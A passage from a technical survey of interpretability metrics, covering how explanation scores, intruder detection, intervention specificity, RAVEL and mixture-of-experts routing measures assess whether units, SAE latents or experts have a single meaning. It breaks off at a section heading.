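*SAEBench* uses a variant of detection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its test set mixes the texts with the strongest activations, texts drawn with probability proportional to their activation, and random texts. The score is the judge's accuracy.

### Scores for the invented unit

Suppose the description of the invented unit is "legal text", the judge recognises legal text perfectly, and the test has equal numbers of active and inactive snippets. The judge predicts that the unit is active on every legal snippet and inactive on the rest. If the active snippets come from the 100 strongest, the judge is right about 95% of them. It is also right about 93.3% of the inactive snippets, since 600 of the 9,000 are legal and it wrongly predicts that the unit is active on those. Balanced accuracy,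 the average of the two figures, is 0.94. If the active snippets come from all 1,000 on which the unit is active, the judge is right about only 40% of them, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.67.

The judge's accuracy on the active snippets equals the unit's purity for legal text. If we sample the active snippets in proportion to their activation, as SAEBench does for some of its snippets, that accuracy equals the weighted purity of 0.56, and balanced accuracy is 0.75.

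The next table compares "legal text" with two other descriptions. For the correlations, the judge predicts 1 for snippets that fit the description and 0 for all others. "Top and random" means half the snippets come from the 100 strongest and half are drawn at random from the whole dataset.

| Description | Balanced accuracy, 100 strongest | Balanced accuracy, all active | Correlation, top and random | Correlation, all snippets |
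|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal text | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Legal or medical text | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Anything except cooking | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Sampling from the top more than doubles the correlation for "legal text". The choice of test can also change which description scores highest, since "legal or medical text" ranks first only on balanced accuracy over all active snippets.

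The score also depends on the inactive snippets. "Anything except cooking" scores badly because it fits most of them. If they were all about cooking, it would get a perfect score, while "legal text" would get only 0.70 over all active snippets.

### Good descriptions of units with several meanings

If a unit fires on all legal text, all Korean script and nothing else, the description "legal text or Korean script" gives it the highest possible detection score, even though its two meanings are unrelated. As with Mu and Andreas's formulas, these scores do not penalise a description for using "or".

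When Paulo and colleagues showed an explainer only a latent's strongest activations, it described the latent as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. This description scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing. When they showed it examples from the whole activation range, its description also covered "buff" in the sense of an enthusiast and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.95. The latent may respond to the letters "buff", which would be one concept if we count spellings but several if we count meanings. Either way, the scores rose because the description listed more of the things that activate the latent.

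*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats a polysemantic unit as an OR of several concepts, so a description that names only one of them is too narrow and should lose points. This makes sense for grading descriptions, but to grade units, one could score each part of a compound description separately. For the invented unit, over all active snippets, "legal text" scores 0.67, "medical text" 0.61, and the combination 0.78. If the parts are unrelated, this gain is evidence of a second meaning. Asking the explainer for a single concept would also help, as would a penalty for length, which Paulo and colleagues say current scores lack.

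A bad description can also give a coherent unit a low score. Another latent in the same paper responded to food, often leftovers. The description based on its strongest activations scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. With examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote something about words next to prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The latent was the same both times. (Some latents score badly for a different reason, which is that their effect on the output is easier to describe than the texts that activate them.)

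Vague descriptions can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the judge only had to recognise that a highlighted "is" was such a verb, but 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs are so common that the description doesn't narrow down which texts activate the latent. Detection can also be too lenient, since the judge doesn't have to find the right token. Using both scores makes these failures easier to spot.

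### Errors that the test texts miss

Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons more thoroughly. These descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the description. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 check whether those passages fitted the description.

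On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the examples they fired on fitted the descriptions. The second figure is their average purity for the described concept, which Huang and colleagues call recall. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

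This does not contradict the high simulation scores. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while half of the texts in the simulation test came from the neuron's strongest activations. Also, five random texts are unlikely to expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

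$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. In the extra-labels test from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, it dropped noticeably for only 54% of real units. Correlation dropped noticeably for only 60% of units on top-and-random samples, but for 99.9% on ordinary samples.

Balanced accuracy barely penalizes overly broad descriptions of rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on one input in 1,000 and we have a perfect description of it. If we broaden the description to fit twice as many inputs, half of its predictions of activity are wrong, but balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995 because the description is still right about nearly all inactive inputs. F1, which combines purity and recall, falls to 0.67 if inputs appear at their natural frequency. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive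 inputs, F1 would also be 0.9995, so switching to F1 doesn't help there.

Scoring a rare latent on a natural sample takes a lot of text. Choosing difficult inactive texts, such as legal texts on which a supposed legal latent doesn't fire, requires less text. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through latents whose dictionary directions are similar to that of the latent being scored.

### Shortcuts and newer judges

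Chen found that a judge can pass some test sets without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their descriptions, stores fuzzing results for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The strongest activation was on the middle token of a 17-token text in 91% of the activating examples for 500 random latents. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges.

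The first figure depends partly on guesswork, because Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the highlights in the inactive examples were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. However, another rule that used only the number of highlighted tokens, not their positions, scored 0.969.

There is little evidence that the judges used these shortcuts. Only 16 examples per judge could show whether it relied on the middle token, and the judges showed no sign of doing so on those examples. But the score itself is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description scores higher. A useful null baseline is to give the judge descriptions of other latents and measure how far the score drops.

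Chen applied this baseline to Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text. The test used ordinary web text cut at random positions, which removes the middle-token shortcut. Across 49 latents, Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The older open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 on the same latents. Both judges therefore used the descriptions, but Jev scored much higher when the descriptions were right.

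Jev also scored higher than GPT-4 on 400 of the original GPT-2 XL neurons, with an average of 0.197 against 0.160. The neurons, descriptions and texts were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the judge. Most of it came from predicting which texts had more activation overall, and about a quarter came from predicting which tokens within a text were active. Scores therefore depend on the judge as well as the units, so a difference between scores from two judges may not reflect a difference between units.

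*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used the intraclass correlation to measure how much scores vary for other reasons. The correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time it is tested, and a value near 0 means the differences between latents are mostly noise. The two figures in each cell are for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

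| What changed between tests | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing new texts from the same source changed most of the ranking. Fuzzing was also sensitive to paraphrases that should not have mattered. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the choices of text, explainer and wording combined.

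The results for random draws may be unusually bad, because each source had only 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used. Requiring ten activating texts per latent would have excluded half of the Apertus-8B latents. More text would probably make the rankings more stable. Average scores over many latents were already fairly steady, so the average for a whole SAE is more trustworthy than the score of any one latent. The paper recommends repeating the test with several draws and reporting how well they agree, along with the text source, the sampling method and the explainer.

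### Intruder detection

Scoring a latent without a written description keeps the explainer's mistakes out of the score. In intruder detection, a judge sees five texts and picks the one that does not activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose used this method to compare strong and weak activations. The intruder activates other latents and has a similar number of highlighted tokens, so the judge can't identify it from the highlights alone.

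Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 0.80 and one in seven scored below 0.30. The next table shows how strongly other scores correlated with these human results.

| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---:|
| Intruder detection by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
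| Intruder detection by Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder detection by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |

The best language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.87, on a smaller set of latents). The models generally rated latents as somewhat less interpretable than people did. Fuzzing and detection agreed less with people, which is unsurprising because they also measure the description. The exact figures call for some caution because the sample is small and the human judges designed the test.

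Intruder detection is more tolerant of polysemantic units than it might appear. Suppose a unit fires equally often on legal text and Korean script, and the intruder is a recipe. A judge who can only group similar texts will do as follows:

- If all four activating texts have the same meaning (probability 1/8), the recipe stands out.
- If they split two and two (3/8), the recipe is the only text without a partner, so it stands out again.
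- If they split three and one (1/2), the judge has to guess between the recipe and the single text.

The expected score is $\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$. With three equally common meanings, it is still 0.56. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as interpretable at 0.5 or above and calls this a conservative bar. The bar is conservative for testing whether a latent has any pattern, since 9 correct answers out of 24 are enough to beat chance at the usual 5% level, but a unit with three unrelated meanings could pass it.

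A unit with several meanings could get a perfect score if each meaning activates it at a different strength. Paulo and Belrose take all four activating texts from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. If a unit fires strongly on legal text and weakly on Korean script, the four texts nearly always share a meaning, and the intruder is easy to find. Their other test, in which the intruder activates the same latent at a different strength, would detect this.

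### Trained and random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores can distinguish a trained language model from a random one. They used fuzzing to score 100 latents from each of their SAEs for trained Pythia models and for copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

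Latents from random models may get high explanation scores because their token entropy is low, and a latent that fires on very few different tokens is easy to describe. A latent that fires only on the word "the" may deserve a high monosemanticity score, whether or not the model has learned anything. Comparison with a random model therefore tests whether an SAE has found *learned* concepts, not whether each of its latents has one meaning. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more in them.

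As a different control, Paulo and colleagues used a random SAE instead of a random language model. Its latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for trained SAEs and 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. Explanation scores can thus be useful for distinguishing a trained SAE from an untrained one, even if they are less useful for identifying what kind of model the SAE was trained on.

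Other results suggest that the model's training does matter. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between the trained and random versions of their smaller models. In reply to their paper, the SAEBench team compared SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher on SAEBench's tests, but the team warns that most of these tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

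Part of the disagreement may come from using different kinds of random model. SAEBench used the model as it was before training. Heap and colleagues tested that version too, but they also drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures of SAE quality, the redrawn models scored closer to the trained model than the untrained one did. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one could therefore overstate how well the scores detect learned concepts.

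## Specificity of interventions on a unit

To find out whether changing a unit affects only one concept, one has to change it inside the model and compare the effect on that concept with the effect on others. The main options are to set the unit's activation to zero (ablation), dampen it, or raise it (steering). The intervention is necessary because a latent that fires only on legal text may have no effect on what the model writes. Deleting latents from the input of a separate classifier, as Filus and Pokuciński did to test TMS, isn't a substitute, because the model itself may not use those latents.

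### Target drop and side effects

Write $D_c$ for the number of percentage points by which an intervention lowers the model's accuracy on inputs with concept $c$. If there are $k$ concepts and $t$ is the target, then

$$\text{specificity} = D_t - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c \neq t} D_c$$

Suppose setting the invented unit to zero lowers accuracy by 12 points on legal text, 10 on medical text, 0 on cooking text and 1 on other text. The specificity for legal text is $12 - (10 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 8.3$ points.

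The unit matters almost as much for medical text as for legal text. The intervention still looks fairly specific by this score, because the mean includes two other topics that hardly changed. A perfectly specific intervention with the same target drop would score 12. Adding ten more topics that the unit doesn't affect would raise the score to 11.2 without reducing the damage to medical text.

Subtracting the worst side effect instead of the mean gives $12 - 10 = 2$, and adding unaffected topics doesn't change this result. With hundreds of concepts, the worst side effect may be mostly noise. Another option is the target's share of the total drop, here $12/23 \approx 0.52$. If a weaker intervention made every drop a tenth as large, this share would stay the same, while the target's drop minus the mean side effect would shrink from 8.3 to 0.8. The share is unstable when all the drops are small,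 and it stops making sense if accuracy on some concepts rises. With only a few concepts, publishing all the drops is easiest.

One can also set a limit on side effects in advance. *SAEBench* tests unlearning by pushing selected latents to negative values to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It considers only settings that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated questions the model could previously answer, in subjects such as history and geography. It then reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among those settings.

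Another test in the same collection, targeted probe perturbation, removes a set of latents for each concept and measures the accuracy of probes for all the concepts. Its score is the average change in accuracy on the target concept minus the average change on the other concepts. The published formula subtracts the accuracy before the intervention from the accuracy after it, so a successful removal gets a negative score unless the sign is reversed. SAEBench's warning about comparing trained and random models applies especially to this score, because probes on a random model start from much lower accuracy. That leaves less room for accuracy to fall, as is also the case for concepts that a model barely recognises.

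### Erasing a concept from a language model

Fereidouni and colleagues used the specificity formula to test whether SAEs make it easier to remove one concept from a model. They changed last-layer activations at the token where the model gives its label for a text. In full masking, they zeroed the units with the highest average activation on the target concept. In partial suppression, they changed a unit's activation by an amount that depended on how closely the unit or its activation was tied to the concept.

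Their own partial method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), estimates the probability $\pi$ that an activation came from the target concept, assuming all concepts are equally likely beforehand. It then multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi$. The invented unit has an activation of 2 on 30.5% of legal snippets, 30% of medical ones, none of the cooking ones and 4.2% of the rest. If the target concept is legal text, $\pi$ is $0.305/0.647 \approx 0.47$, and APP reduces the activation from 2 to about 1.06. An activation of 10 almost certainly comes from legal text, with $\pi \approx 0.99$, so APP would reduce it to about 0.07.

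However, APP does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean, because estimates of $\pi$ are unreliable there. The invented unit's legal activations have a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 2.88, so APP changes nothing above about 8.8. It would dampen the ambiguous activations of 2 but not the clearly legal activations of 10. The rule suits bell-shaped distributions, which Fereidouni and colleagues say their units tend to have, but not a unit that is usually off and occasionally very active.

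The table compares APP with full masking on Gemma-2-2B, using the sparser of its two SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The first three columns of numbers are in percentage points. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase indicates general damage to the model's language ability.

| Dataset and model | Method | Target drop | Mean drop elsewhere | Specificity | Perplexity increase |
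|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts of speech, base model | APP | 27.6 | 5.1 | 22.4 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech, base model | Full masking | 71.0 | 59.4 | 11.5 | 22.87 |
| Parts of speech, SAE | APP | 58.1 | 27.8 | 30.2 | 0.34 |
| Parts of speech, SAE | Full masking | 67.6 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 1.71 |
| News topics, base model | APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 34.7 | 0.39 |
| News topics, base model | Full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 9.6 | 16.91 |
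| News topics, SAE | APP | 62.4 | 2.2 | 60.1 | 0.23 |
| News topics, SAE | Full masking | 67.4 | 7.1 | 60.2 | 4.76 |

On parts of speech, full masking of the SAE removed all four concepts equally. On news topics, it was less specific than APP when measured by the model's confidence in the correct label. Full masking lowered confidence by 43.4 points for the target topic and 42.8 points for the others, while APP lowered it by 41.2 points for the target and raised it by 3.1 for the others. Full masking appears as specific as APP when measured by accuracy, because the model still chose the right label for most articles on the other topics, though by a narrow margin.

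Across all the Gemma tests, interventions on SAEs were more specific than interventions on the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons using APP, but in only 19 of 40 using full masking. APP also caused the smallest increase in perplexity every time. For the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, interventions on the SAE were again mostly more specific, but APP on news topics raised perplexity by 4.24, compared with 0.18 for the base model. The gap was similar on the other four datasets.

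Fereidouni and colleagues found that specificity correlated with their Jensen-Shannon separability score at 0.77 for the average of four partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. They take the gap as evidence that partial methods make better use of separable activations. But with only 35 combinations of model and dataset, a gap of 0.11 could be due to chance. Part of both correlations comes from the difference between base models and SAEs. For the 20 combinations that involve Gemma's SAEs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.56 for the partial methods.

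A bigger limitation is that each of these points represents a whole layer, and the interventions changed many units in that layer at once. The correlations therefore don't show that a *single* unit with a high separability score affects only one concept.

### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

An intervention that lowers accuracy on a concept may have damaged the model's ability to use that concept without changing its representation. A stricter test is to replace one value of the concept with another and check whether the output changes to match. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this idea, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

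Suppose we want to test whether a group of latents represents a city's continent. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents' activations. Then we run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the latents' activations at the city's name with the recorded ones, and see whether the answer changes from Europe to Asia. We make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. RAVEL scores the two halves separately:

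- *Cause* is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other city's value.
- *Isolation* is the share of cases in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. If the test uses only questions that the model answers correctly, an intervention that does nothing scores 0% on cause and 100% on isolation, which averages to 50%. On cities and other entities that were not in the training data, the SAE that Huang and colleagues trained for Llama2-7B scored 48.6% overall. Replacing the model's entire representation of the entity scored 40.5%, and the best method, which learned a group of directions from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1%. The SAE therefore scored no better than doing nothing, although its latents may well have had some of the intended effect.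 Larger groups of latents or directions generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores, so the two separate scores are more informative than their average.

Isolation can also hide side effects. RAVEL has six attributes for cities, so if changing a city's country always changed its language but none of the other four attributes, isolation would still be 0.8.

Some side effects are correct inferences. If an intervention makes the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia, but perfect isolation would require it to keep Paris in Europe. Huang and colleagues found that none of their five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. They accept that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, and treat this as evidence about how the model organises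 its knowledge. A low isolation score for a unit may therefore reflect a relation between the concepts rather than a second meaning.

*SAEBench* includes a version of RAVEL that learns which latents to transfer from one city to another. Scores on it generally rose with the number of latents active at a time, but the separability score and MS usually favoured sparser SAEs. The choice of dictionary can therefore depend on whether one tests activations or effects.

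### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

A unit can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately. They first projected each latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary (the logit lens) and kept the top 20 tokens, the ones the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output.

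The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they raised the latent's activation by a large amount while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If its probability is $p$, its rank is $r$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is

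$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

minus the same quantity without the intervention, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt.

In Gemma-2-2B, one latent that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Raising it moderately did not bring the concept into the model's output, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, for "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

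Among 6,800 latents from two sizes of Gemma, few scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. However, a latent with consistent triggers can still get an input score of 0. For example, a latent that fired only on phrases such as "she brushed her" and promoted "hair" would score 0 despite having a single meaning. The output score depends on one promoted token, so it does not measure specificity, and a latent that promoted both "hair" and "contract" could score well.

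Arad and colleagues found the output score useful for choosing latents to steer with. After discarding latents with low output scores, they report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE results in the original paper on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In their own replication, the same filter raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (a factor of 1.2). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

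The same difference affects written descriptions. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on a unit's activating texts with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. To test a description against the unit's effects, they raised the unit's activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. For one group of Gemma SAEs, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from activating texts and 57% with descriptions from promoted tokens. Descriptions from activating texts were usually better at predicting what activates the unit.

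Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma latents. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the promoted tokens suggested a broader version of the concept in the activating texts. For another 23, the descriptions covered different but compatible aspects. For example, one of these latents fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which may be because it helps the model write "trade war" or "bidding war". The descriptions of the remaining 13 had no clear relation. An explanation score based on activating texts could be high for any of these latents, even though the description would often be little help in predicting the effect of changing them.

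### Selectivity and importance

Researchers studying image classifiers had already questioned the link between what activates a unit and what it contributes. Morcos and colleagues set individual units to zero and compared the damage with the units' class selectivity (CCMAS, above). The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relation in later layers. Replacing selectivity with mutual information gave similar results.

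Morcos and colleagues measured damage by the total loss over all classes, which is a poor way to detect specialised units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing more selective units tended to cause less damage overall but more damage to the most affected class. The two papers' findings can both be correct, but the class-by-class results are much more relevant to specificity.

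With youth hostels as the target, the mean-based specificity of the bed unit is nearly 23 points, because the remaining damage is averaged over 364 other classes. Subtracting the worst side effect instead of the mean gives only 8. Neither number summarises the unit well, because it seems to detect beds and the list has no class for beds. Zhou and colleagues summarised each unit by its largest drop in any class. With 200 test images per class, a single image counts for half a point, so the largest of 365 drops is partly luck unless one chooses the class using separate images.

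Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units at all. Ablation can't answer this because the rest of the network learned to work with the removed unit, so they added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded the average class selectivity of the hidden units. Penalising selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2% for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. For a CIFAR-10 network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. They also found that the penalty hadn't just moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

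This is strong evidence that a network can perform well without class-selective hidden units, but weaker evidence about monosemanticity, because a unit with one meaning, such as a wheel detector, can respond to several classes. If units in an early layer are highly selective for the output classes, the network might even have learned narrow shortcuts instead of reusable parts.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews such work and also describes conflicting results for language models. In one study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. In another, removing a well-known sentiment neuron barely affected how well the model detected sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating in advance on which inputs performance should drop. For example, if single neurons for curves matter, removing them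 should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over several neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

### What can distort the test

The strength of an intervention can matter as much as the choice of unit. If it is too weak, nothing changes, and if it is too strong, the model produces nonsense whatever the unit represents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Fereidouni and colleagues made no such adjustment in their comparison. For parts of speech in the base model, full masking lowered target accuracy by 71 points, while APP lowered it by 28. Full masking might have had fewer side effects if it had lowered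 target accuracy only as much as APP did. One can check this by varying the strength and plotting the side effects against the drop in target accuracy.

The replacement value matters too. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because many units are usually off. The invented unit's average is 0.28, a value it never takes, and using it would change the activation on all 9,000 snippets where the unit is inactive. Zero is just as unnatural for a dense neuron whose activation is rarely near zero. RAVEL avoids impossible values for the feature itself by taking them from a real input, but there may be no input that produces Tokyo's value together with the rest of Paris's representation.

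Other units can compensate for the removal of the one under test. If two latents are identical, removing either may have no effect, in which case both get a specificity of 0, the same as a latent that the model doesn't use. Removing units together helps to distinguish these cases. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered that accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect. Steering has a related problem when a concept is split across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that latents whose directions closely match that of a probe for the target behaviour have similar steering effects, so success with one latent doesn't show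 that it alone represents the concept.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction introduces error that can change the output even when no latent is altered, a caveat that Huang and colleagues acknowledge for their SAE results. If this error added 3 points to the drop on every topic, the invented unit's drops would become 15, 13, 3 and 4. The mean-based specificity would still be 8.3, but the target's share would fall from 0.52 to 0.43. It is therefore best to measure the drops from the unaltered reconstruction, or to subtract only the latent's contribution, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, from the original activations.

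Correlated concepts are harder to deal with. If most medical snippets in a test set are about malpractice suits, removing a purely legal unit will lower accuracy on medical text. *SAEBench* has a test that breaks such a correlation deliberately. It trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. It then removes the latents most related to gender and tests the classifier on all four combinations. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

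$$\frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the ideal is 90%, the score is 0.5. Latents that mix gender with profession would score worse, because removing them would also remove information the classifier needs. The equivalent for the invented unit would be a test set with equal numbers of medical texts with and without legal content. A drop of 10 points on the texts without legal content would be good evidence that the unit has a medical role of its own.

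## Scoring the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

Most of these scores also work for experts, once one has decided when an expert counts as active. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies the hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the current token) by a matrix, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights. The layer's output is

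$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in \text{selected}} g_i(\mathbf{x})\,E_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $E_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its routing weight. This weight can serve as the expert's activation, and it is zero for every expert outside the selection.

In the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, the router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token. Training often includes a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts, so each OLMoE expert receives roughly 12.5% of tokens. An expert's purity for a concept that occurs in 1% of tokens therefore can't exceed about 0.08. An expert also has many neurons (1,024 in OLMoE), and it can use different ones for different inputs.

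### First choice, any selection or a minimum weight

For experts, choosing which routing decisions to count replaces choosing an activation threshold. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define "domain specialization" as the share of a domain's tokens for which an expert is among the top $k$ choices. With uniform routing, this share would be 1.6% for first choices ($k=1$) and 12.5% for any selection ($k=8$). Domain specialization is a form of recall, because its denominator is the domain's tokens. One expert in OLMoE's first layer processes nearly all tokens from arXiv papers, but that doesn't show that it processes few tokens from other domains.

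A minimum routing weight is hard to transfer between models. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that DeepSeek's model converts scores to weights before selecting experts, while Mixtral does so afterwards. If two selected experts have weights of 0.2 and 0.1 under DeepSeek's method, they have 0.67 and 0.33 under Mixtral's. A minimum of 0.3 would count neither expert under DeepSeek's method but both under Mixtral's. The weight also doesn't measure the size of the expert's output $E_i(\mathbf{x})$, which can be close to zero even when the weight is high.

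An invented example shows how much the choice of labels matters too. A layer routes each token to two of its eight experts. The dataset has 8,000 tokens, 500 for each combination of four sources and four topics. The table counts the tokens for which one particular expert is the first choice.

| Source | Medicine | Finance | Climate | Sport | All topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scientific papers | 230 | 220 | 220 | 210 | 880 |
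| News | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Novels | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Chat | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| All sources | 260 | 250 | 250 | 240 | 1,000 |

The expert looks specialised by source, with a purity of 0.88 and an effective number of 1.6 sources. By topic, its purity is 0.26, compared with 0.25 expected by chance, and its effective number of topics is 4.0. Suppose the expert is also the second choice for 220 tokens from papers and 260 from each other source. Counting both first and second choices lowers its purity for papers to 0.55 and raises the effective number of sources to 3.3.

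Neither set of labels necessarily describes what the expert does. If those 1,000 first-choice tokens are exactly the digits, brackets and mathematical symbols in the dataset, the expert is a perfect detector of symbols. It looks like a detector of papers only because 88% of the symbols are in papers. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) deals with this problem by training a classifier to separate domain-specific tokens from generic ones, such as digits and punctuation, and applying domain labels only to the domain-specific tokens.

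*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) computes the entropy of the tokens that each expert receives. The normalised entropy averaged 0.330 with the paper's router and 0.366 with a standard one, so the new router's experts had slightly narrower vocabularies. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) instead computes the entropy of the experts that process a given language. This measure is closer to completeness than to purity, and it can be low even when the experts serve many languages. If the router selects eight experts per token, the effective number of experts for a language can't fall below eight.

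### Routing information above a shuffled baseline

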